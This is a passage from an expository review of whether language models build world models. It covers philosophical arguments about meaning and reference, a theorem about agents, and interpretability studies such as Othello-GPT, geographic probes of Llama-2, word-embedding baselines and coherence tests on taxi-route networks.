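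Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question the assumption that meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such thing can exist. A country could print its postage stamps on clear glass, make them larger than a house or track them entirely online, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so they can't determine the concept's meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think this meaning comes mainly from the concept's relations to others, such as payment, letters and delivery, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory.

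In logic, for example, a symbol means "and" if joining two true statements with it gives a true statement and every other combination gives a false one. The symbol doesn't have to resemble or point to anything. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, much as some people don't know that water is H₂O, but it may know other parts of the word's role.

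They support this with a result on translation. Researchers had aligned the word representations of text-trained models in different languages well enough to translate, without knowing beforehand which words had the same meaning. Bender and Koller discuss similar systems and admit that if these became as accurate as systems trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their view. They would answer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is consistent, but it makes their claim about meaning harder to test by what a system can do.

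One difficulty for Piantadosi and Hill is that similar representations for similar words are only part of a conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. Someone might know that stamps are closely related to letters but be unable to infer that an unstamped letter may not arrive.

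General knowledge of this kind also differs from a model of a particular situation. A system could know everything about the role of "letter" and still lose track of which letter is in which drawer. Borchmann (2025) argues in *Language Models Model Language* that a language model should be judged by whether it has mastered the relational logic of the text it was given, and compares asking for more to asking that a calculator understand what "1+2" truly means. That standard is reasonable for "justice" and for arithmetic, but it doesn't help someone who asks whether a certain bridge is open today.

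Unlike Piantadosi and Hill, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that reference matters, and they argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's words may refer anyway. Suppose a student called Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete, and repeats it in a text message. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke has still said something about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

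Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the sceptics that a language model's training data are more than bare forms, since they come with a history of people using them to refer. They take their examples from externalism, a tradition in philosophy. In one example, a speaker named Luke has no experience of Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. His word "Peano" still refers to the man because Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts.

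The remaining question is whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They also distinguish whether the model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Their conclusion is compatible with much of Bender and Koller's, because a word the model produces could refer to Peano even if the model hasn't learned what the word refers to.

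Externalism also creates a problem for Piantadosi and Hill's further claim that having the right relations between concepts lets you determine what a word refers to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone had studied chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences about "water" but would have referred to different substances. Relations between words therefore can't determine reference on their own.

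Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a chatbot's words can refer to real things, it doesn't follow that the chatbot has a model of the world. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Their account makes reference easy to achieve, which supports the claim that a chatbot's sentences are about real things but also makes reference poor evidence that the chatbot can predict anything about them.

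### Predicting text by modelling what produced it

A more direct argument starts from the training task, which is to predict what people write. Their writing depends partly on what they know and what is going on around them, so a system that predicts it well may have to recover some of that information. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement.

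Predicting words could require tracking a state, as in a large hypothetical collection of transcripts of a game with three cups. In each transcript, a performer hides a pea under the left cup, calls out 40 swaps of two randomly chosen cups, and then says which cup the pea is under. Anyone who misses even one swap has only a one-in-three chance of naming the right cup. A network that assigns equal probability to the three cups has an average loss of 1.10 on the last word, while one that tracks the pea's position has a loss close to zero. Training therefore favours a network with some internal counterpart of that position, even though its only input is text.

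How strongly training favours tracking the pea in a shell game depends on how often such games occur in the text. If one token in a million depends on the pea, tracking it perfectly lowers the average loss by only about 0.000001 per token. A network might lower the loss more by predicting commas slightly better. We should therefore expect a network trained to predict text to learn facts that often affect the wording more readily than facts that seldom do.

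Piantadosi and Hill use embedding theorems from physics to argue that a string of words can contain enough information to recover a complicated situation. The state of a swinging pendulum, for example, consists of its angle and its velocity. One reading of the angle doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving, but two readings a moment apart do, so a record of angles alone can reveal both. In 1980, Packard and colleagues showed that a one-dimensional record is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions.

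The comparison is suggestive, but conversations don't follow fixed equations as a pendulum does, and writers omit things, lie and change the subject. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of meaning could plausibly be inferred from text, and that intuition is a poor guide to which ones. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often correctly positioned the parts of a protein that would surround one. However, AlphaFold learned from protein structures, which record chemistry much more directly than prose records most subjects.

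The argument has two larger gaps. First, a model can predict data well without representing the process that produced it. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses without knowing what caused them, and a network might likewise find regularities in text that predict well without matching their cause. Second, text comes most directly from people's beliefs and habits of speech, as Piantadosi and Hill acknowledge when they write that human conceptual roles generated the text. A perfect predictor of medieval writing about the planets would need a good model of medieval astronomy, including its mistakes.

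The argument makes it likely that language models learn to model some things by predicting text, but it doesn't show which things. Piantadosi and Hill call the question empirical. They argue that we can't tell what meanings a system has from its architecture, training data or objective, so we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

### What the number of possible sentences rules out

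Another common argument is that language models can't just be repeating what they have stored, because there are too many possible sentences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. That is roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, so no model can have stored them all. A corpus of ten trillion words contains at most 10¹³ different strings of this length.

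Most of the 10⁸⁰ strings are gibberish, so the comparison exaggerates how many a fluent speaker has to handle. But even if only ten words were sensible at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings, ten million times as many as the corpus could contain. A model that handles new sentences of this length well must be generalising, which means using what it learned from some strings to handle others.

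This answers one of Bender and Koller's arguments. They reject the suggestion that enough text might let the octopus keep up its pretence, arguing that people constantly have new things to say and that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. The octopus wouldn't have to memorise them all if it could learn rules that also apply to messages it had never seen.

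Those rules needn't be about the world, though. The toy model in the first section learned from five true sentences and generalises to ten new ones, all of them grammatical and false, such as "Madrid is the capital of Italy". A program with a single template of ten blanks, and 100 suitable words for each blank, can produce 10²⁰ different sentences while storing only about a thousand words.

Larger models generalise more flexibly. In Borchmann's example, a counting model treats "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" as unrelated because they share no words. A neural network can represent "cats" and "dogs" by similar lists of numbers and apply what it learned about one to the other. This explains how the network can write a plausible sentence about Lily's dogs, but the sentence could still be false, since Lily may not have any dogs.

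As with chess, a large number of possible cases is stronger evidence for a world model when the answers also have to be right. The pea game has 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, possible sequences of swaps, and rules of thumb that ignore even one swap do no better than chance. A system that always named the right cup on new sequences would almost certainly have an internal state that tracked the pea's position. Most writing is less demanding, because a vague or conventional continuation is often good enough.

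In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with enough tape to store every possible one-hour conversation in which one side sounds like an ordinary person. Whenever someone types a message, a simple program finds a recording that begins with the conversation so far and returns the next reply in it. The machine would converse as well as a person for an hour, only by looking up replies.

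Block used the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. In his view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. The machine keeps track of its place on the tape but has no state that represents the weather or the other person's mood. Like the maker of the tide table, whoever selected the sensible conversations had to know about such things.

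*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's explanation, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent. For the present question, the weaker claim that sensible conversation doesn't logically require a world model is enough, and Block's example establishes it if we ignore physical limits.

A real system has limited storage. An hour of typing at 40 words a minute comes to 2,400 words, and with ten sensible choices for each word, Block's machine would need to store about 10²⁴⁰⁰ conversations on its tape. A language model therefore can't work by looking up replies in a complete table, as Block's machine does. But it could still work in many ways that fall between a complete table and a complete model of the world, including grammar, word similarity, partial tables and models of a few subjects.

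### A theorem about agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some kinds of competence require a world model, but their proof applies to agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. They showed that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is closer to Craik's idea of a model that predicts the effects of actions than to a picture of the current state.

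The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can see the complete state.
- The agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

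The proof gives the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it, and then shuts again. The agent can ring a bell to bet that the door will open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or flick a switch to bet that it will open more than k times. A capable agent chooses the bet it is more likely to win. If it flicks the switch when k is 29 and rings the bell when k is 30, the door probably opens about 30 per cent of the time. Repeating this for other states and actions gives a model of the whole environment.

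Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that is always as successful as possible, the maximum error is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent is only half as successful as possible, the maximum at 51 steps rises to 0.14. Agents that can reach longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models, even if they often fail.

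They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on average. This suggests the result doesn't require agents to be competent at every goal, at least in small artificial environments.

In a second theorem in the same paper, Richens and colleagues show that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Predicting one token at a time only loosely resembles this case, because a model's probabilities for single tokens also multiply together to give probabilities for whole passages.

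The theorem doesn't cover a system that only predicts text, mainly because such a system has no goals to reach. Its training loss measures how well it predicts what people wrote, whereas the theorem requires success at steering an environment. If we treat the text itself as the environment and each new token as an action, every action has the trivial effect of adding that token to the text. The theorem also requires that the system be able to return to an earlier state, which it can't do because the text keeps getting longer. If the environment is instead the world that the text describes, a system that only predicts text doesn't act in it.

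*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose their actions partly at random. For the random agents, the theorem requires at least half the best possible success rate, and the guaranteed accuracy is lower. This brings the theorem closer to real systems, which rarely see everything, but it is still about agents with goals.

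Readers could also misread the word "contain" in the title of Richens and colleagues' paper. They prove that an outsider can recover a model from the agent's choices, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses such a model to plan. In the previous section's terms, their result is closer to decoding than to use.

The theorem becomes more relevant when developers give a language model goals and tools, for example by asking it to repair a program and letting it run the program to check the repair. If the model could achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps in such an environment, its choices would have to encode how the environment responds to its actions. This would be true whether the model had learned those responses from text or through interaction, so the theorem wouldn't show that text alone was enough.

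## What has been found inside language models

To find out what a particular network has learned from text, researchers read and change its internal numbers. They have found strong evidence of a world model in small networks trained on the board game Othello. Results on large language models are harder to interpret, partly because much simpler word statistics contain some of the same information about the world.

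### How probes and interventions work

A network's activations are the numbers that its layers compute for each token. The smallest version of Llama-2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 4,096 of them per token in each layer. To build a probe that reads latitude from them, a researcher would:

1. collect thousands of place names with known latitudes;
2. run the network on each name and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token of the name;
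3. use most of the names to find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum comes close to the true latitude;
4. test the same weights on the names left out.

Probing doesn't change the language model. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, while a nonlinear probe uses a small neural network.

Researchers often score such predictions with R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their average. Suppose three towns lie at latitudes of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and a probe predicts 10, 30 and 50. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances add up to 1,800, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or about 0.89. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

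A high score doesn't show that the network uses the information, because the researcher supplies the right answers in step 3, and the probe's thousands of adjustable weights can pick out a pattern that has no effect on any later layer. The probe may also assemble the fact from simpler information. If a network recorded only each place's country, a probe could learn one latitude per country and appear to have found a map. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, so probing an untrained network is a useful comparison.

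To intervene, the researcher runs the network up to some layer and changes the activations there so that the probe's output indicates a different fact, such as a white disc instead of a black one. The remaining layers then compute the network's output from the changed activations. Almost any damage to the activations would change that output, so the researcher checks whether it changes in the specific way that would follow from the new fact.

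### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from games of Othello. The two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four squares are filled at the start, so the network's vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each remaining square. The training data don't include the rules, the shape of the board or which squares are neighbours.

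One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5 per cent of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every training game with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

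Making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model, so the researchers also trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20 per cent of squares wrong, or about 13 per board, only slightly better than a probe of an untrained network. A nonlinear probe got 1.7 per cent wrong, or about one square per board, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25 per cent. The nonlinear probe was therefore reading something the network had learned, and not just reconstructing the board from traces of the moves.

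*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe trained to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view was 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for the labels "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't express this either-or rule. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong labels.

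Both groups then changed the network's internal representation of the board. Suppose one of the player's discs, an opposing disc and an empty square are next to each other in a line, in that order. The player can move to the empty square because that traps the opposing disc. If an intervention changes the opposing disc to one of the player's own, the move no longer traps anything on that line, and the network should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal.

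Li and colleagues made 1,000 such changes to positions that can occur in real games. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. They had to repeat the change at several successive layers, because otherwise the later layers partly restored the original board from the record of moves.

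The experiment also included 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. On these boards, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for them from any game, so this result is especially good evidence that it computes legal moves from an internal board.

The linear code made the interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could turn an opposing disc into one of the player's own by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc left even fewer errors, an average of 0.02.

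They also traced part of how the network works out the board. A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so to tell whether it is empty, the network only needs to detect whether its token has appeared. Components called attention heads in the first layer pass this information from earlier tokens to later ones. Immediately after this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Further on, the network also represents which discs have just changed colour, and intervening on this representation altered its moves too.

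The network seems to combine its world model, the internal board, with shortcuts, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected of more general systems. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may use a simpler heuristic at that stage. But changing the internal board then still changed the predicted moves to match, with an average of 0.11 errors.

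Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board, and report that the models' board features were very similar. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network's design.

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained to predict the next token can learn more than which tokens follow which. It is weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary language, because every token in its training data changed the same small board according to fixed rules, whereas sentences describe many different situations and often leave out most of the details.

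### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. They ran Llama-2 on the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, as well as on artworks, news headlines and places in the United States and New York. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death.

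Depending on the size of the model, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death. Nonlinear probes were hardly any better. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference, so it seems to compute the location whenever it reads the name. Scores for places in New York City were much lower, at 0.22 to 0.36, probably because few people write about most of its schools and bridges.

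Gurnee and Tegmark describe these results as evidence for "basic ingredients of a world model", not a complete one. They also tested whether the network might record only which country each place is in. They trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the coordinates of places there. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. For the largest model, the average error rose from 7 to 16 per cent, while random guessing would give 50 per cent. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which a probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude.

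They also found individual units in the network that responded to location or date. In one experiment, they fixed a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model at different values while the model completed sentences such as "[song] by [artist] was written in 19". Changing this unit alone changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. An intervention like this can show that a unit affects the model's output, which a probe can't, but this one covered only one unit and a few examples. It also doesn't show that the model uses dates to work out anything else, such as whether two people could have met.

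### Similar results from word statistics

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this information is available from word associations alone. He repeated the analysis of world places and historical figures with the same names, the same split into training and test items, and the same kind of linear probe, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings. For a name such as "St. Peter's Basilica", he averaged the vectors (lists of numbers) for its words.

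Three published sets of static embeddings predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, without any network processing the names. To see what the probes could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of places further east or west. Words with British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", were closer to eastern places, and the names of American universities were closer to western ones. A probe can combine many such associations into a rough estimate of longitude.

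Averaged word vectors also can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which give each place or person its own fixed vector. Each is computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table compares these article vectors with Llama-2-7B (the smallest Llama-2 model) and Pythia-2.8B (another open language model). It covers only names that have an article vector, which are easier for every method.

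| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

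For year of death, the R² of the article vectors is statistically indistinguishable from that of Llama-2-7B. For places, Llama-2-7B is clearly better, and R² understates the difference because squaring the errors gives the largest ones most of the weight. Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 kilometres, a third of the median error for the article vectors. Pythia-2.8B's median error is half that of the article vectors, although their R² scores for coordinates are similar.

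Most of the language models' advantage in R² comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. For GloVe, the figures were 0.06 and 0.05. None of the methods could reliably put people from the same century in order.

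Llama-2-7B did better in a further analysis by Barenholtz. He removed everything from its activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53, probably because differences between countries no longer dominated the fit. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore contains some information about geography within countries that neither country labels nor these static vectors explain. That information could still come from richer word associations, since the model learned from much more text and can use context.

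In a harder test than leaving out one country, Barenholtz trained the probes without any places from one continent. None of the methods generalised well. Even Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the same average position for every place. When he left out a block of years instead, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

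The result for continents is evidence against a simple internal map from which a linear probe can read latitude and longitude everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds of map. Alaska and eastern Siberia are neighbours, for instance, but their longitudes differ by more than 300 degrees. A linear probe trained without data from one side of the globe might therefore fail there even if the network represented the globe well. This doesn't explain the poor result for latitude.

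Word associations can reveal emotions as well as places. In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues decoded characters' emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories that another researcher had generated from the same instructions. This method identified the right one of 12 emotions for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with 8 per cent for random guesses. Stories about grief tend to share vocabulary, even if the word "grief" never appears.

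Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. He acknowledges that the article vectors have an unfair advantage, because each belongs to a place or person that someone has already identified, while a language model must work out which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place names. The largest language model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones may do better. His comparison also doesn't bear on intervention experiments, such as those on Othello-GPT or on Gurnee and Tegmark's unit for dates.

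He argues convincingly for the narrower conclusion that decoding alone can't distinguish a model of the world from word associations that reflect the world. Static vectors, like the printed tide table, contain the information but don't compute anything with it.

### Structure that a model forms but doesn't use

A probe for the location of Rome tests what a model learned in training. In a conversation, a model also has to represent new situations from the prompt, such as which letter is in which drawer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use these representations.

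One experiment assigns unrelated words to the squares of a grid. A program wanders between neighbouring squares and lists the words it passes, and the model receives only this list. After enough steps, the model's activations begin to reflect the grid, with similar activations for words on neighbouring squares. The words have no such relation in ordinary text, so static embeddings can't account for this structure.

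Lepori and colleagues measured the match by correlating, across pairs of words, the distance between the words' activations with the number of steps between the words on the grid. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, all of which outsiders can download and inspect. They used grids of 16 and 25 squares and lines of the same lengths.

The models' first task was to name a word that could come next in the list. They usually succeeded when they were just continuing the list. They had much more trouble when the list was part of a user's request, which put a few formatting tokens between the list and the answer. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases, so the failure wasn't due to a worse representation. Longer lists didn't solve the problem.

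In a second task, the prompt followed the list with examples of a hidden rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to another word. On the 16-square grid, they were right about 40 per cent of the time. For a rule that moved one square down, naming any word that had appeared next to the given one would be right about 30 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75 per cent, so learning the rule from examples wasn't the main difficulty.

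Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are "largely inert", meaning that the models form them but mostly can't use them in the tasks. More precisely, the models may not carry the structure forward from the list to the examples of the rule. When the same words appeared again in the examples, their activations reflected the grid less well than they had during the list. The models do make some use of the structure, since 40 per cent on the two-square rule is far more than random guessing among 16 words would achieve.

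The experiment also included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, all of which write out intermediate reasoning before answering. They did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models gave almost perfect answers when the prompt included the coordinates. These systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Their activations aren't public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether they formed the grid internally. The results from the open models are more important here because they show that a representation can pass the decoding test and still do little to help a model answer.

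### Changing representations in larger models

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have intervened on much larger models. In 2025 they published a method called circuit tracing, which Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to approximate the model's internal calculations using units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. This let them trace how features affected one another and the answer for a given prompt. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing activations in Claude itself.

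In one example, Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active, although the prompt didn't mention Texas, and helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude seems to have represented the state as an intermediate step and used it to find the capital, because a simple association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not have produced that change.

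The diagram also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude combined a two-step calculation with a shortcut, much as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game. The researchers reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example shows that a language model can use an internal fact about the world this way, but not how often it does.

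Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that Claude can both put into words and use for many purposes. They took the idea from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. The representations they found, called the J-space, occupy a band of the model's intermediate layers. The "J" comes from the Jacobian lens, the tool they used to find them. A Jacobian describes how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

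Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that once a representation of France is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation, write grammatically and recall simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic describes as its higher-order cognitive functions.

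If this result holds up, it goes further than Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, because the same internal representation contributes to answers to several questions and removing the J-space has specific effects. The experiment also suggests that much of Claude's fluency doesn't depend on the representations it uses for more demanding reasoning. But a shared workspace isn't necessarily a world model. Claude could have a representation of France available for many purposes without keeping accurate track of a complicated situation there.

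Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's weights, so they have to rely partly on Anthropic's account. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed the work with Anthropic before publication. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), notes that the report changed during these discussions, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model. The commentary and the reproduction are useful checks, but neither is a full replication on Claude.

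### Which tests the studies pass

These studies provide the most evidence on two of the four tests for a world model, decoding and use, and much less on coherence. Vafa and colleagues scored Othello networks for coherence and transfer in separate experiments. The table gives the results for the other three tests.

| System studied | Decoding | Use | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT (Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues) | Passes | Passes, even on impossible boards | Not tested in these two papers |
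| Llama-2 (Gurnee and Tegmark) | Passes, but static vectors recover much of the same information | Passes for dates, in a few examples with one unit | Not tested |
| Static vectors (Barenholtz) | Pass in part | Not applicable, because they compute nothing | Not applicable |
| Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on word grids (Lepori and colleagues) | Pass | Mostly fail when other tokens come before the answer | Mostly fail |
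| Claude 3.5 Haiku (circuit tracing) | Passes for the features traced | Passes on selected prompts | Not tested directly |
| Claude's J-space (Gurnee and colleagues) | Passes | Passes, by Anthropic's account | Some evidence, since one representation serves several questions |

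## Where good predictions come without a coherent model

A coherent system must treat two routes to the same state alike. The experiments on internal representations provide little evidence about whether models do this. Vafa and colleagues tested it in 2024 on networks that predict taxi routes. The networks gave excellent directions but behaved as if they had no consistent map of the city.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

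The researchers took only the start and end of each Manhattan ride from New York taxi records for early 2014, then worked out the turns from a street map with 4,580 intersections. The networks' training data included these routes but not the map itself. Each training example gives the starting intersection and the destination, followed by a compass direction for every move, such as "N" or "SW".

The researchers made three sets of training routes. The first contained the shortest route for each taxi ride. For the second, they added imaginary traffic at random before working out the shortest routes. For the third, they didn't use the taxi records and instead generated routes by choosing a random legal move at each intersection. They trained a transformer from scratch on each set, with 89 million weights for the first and 1.5 billion for each of the other two.

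All three networks gave legal routes for at least 96 per cent of new pairs of starting points and destinations. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases. Nearly 100 per cent of the networks' next moves were legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy.

The networks did much worse on coherence. In the next table, compression measures whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike, and distinction measures whether it tells different states apart. The last three columns give the share of routes that were legal when the researchers forced random detours.

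| Training routes | Tokens | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | Detours at 1% of moves | Detours at 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The coherence scores depend on the threshold for accepting a move, which is 1 per cent in the table. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression score rises to 0.99, but its recall on distinction falls to 0.11. At one in 10,000 it does fairly well on both, with 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall. The other two networks scored no higher than 0.34 for recall at any threshold the researchers tried.

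The scores may also underrate the network trained on shortest routes. It learned to give a low probability to any move that leads away from the destination, so it can rule out a street on one ride but allow it on another. The detour test is fairer because the network can take any legal route that reaches the destination.

In that test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal move, or detour, after checking that the taxi could still reach its destination. The shortest routes average about 38 moves, so if 1 per cent of moves were detours, roughly a third of rides would have at least one. Nearly a third of the routes failed at that rate, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail. The random-walk network did much better, completing 51 per cent of routes even when three-quarters of its moves were replaced by the legal move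 it ranked lowest.

Varied training data probably helped because shortest routes leave out most of what a map contains. They never include a taxi circling a block or recovering from a mistake. Legal moves in the wrong direction are as rare in these routes as moves through buildings, so training on them does little to teach a network the difference. In a random walk, every legal move from an intersection is equally likely, and taxis arrive there by many routes. To predict these moves, a network has to learn which streets leave each intersection.

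The random-walk network also had the most training data. But the network trained on routes with traffic did slightly worse on random detours than the one trained on shortest routes, even though it was the same size and had 14 times as much data. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

To picture the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, the researchers asked it for 6,400 routes between random places. Their program used the real intersections, added real streets wherever the directions matched them, and invented a street only when the directions would otherwise have been impossible. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, the researchers drew a second map from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's own. This map was much closer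 to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors weren't just occasional slips in following a good map.

### A better map than the directions suggest

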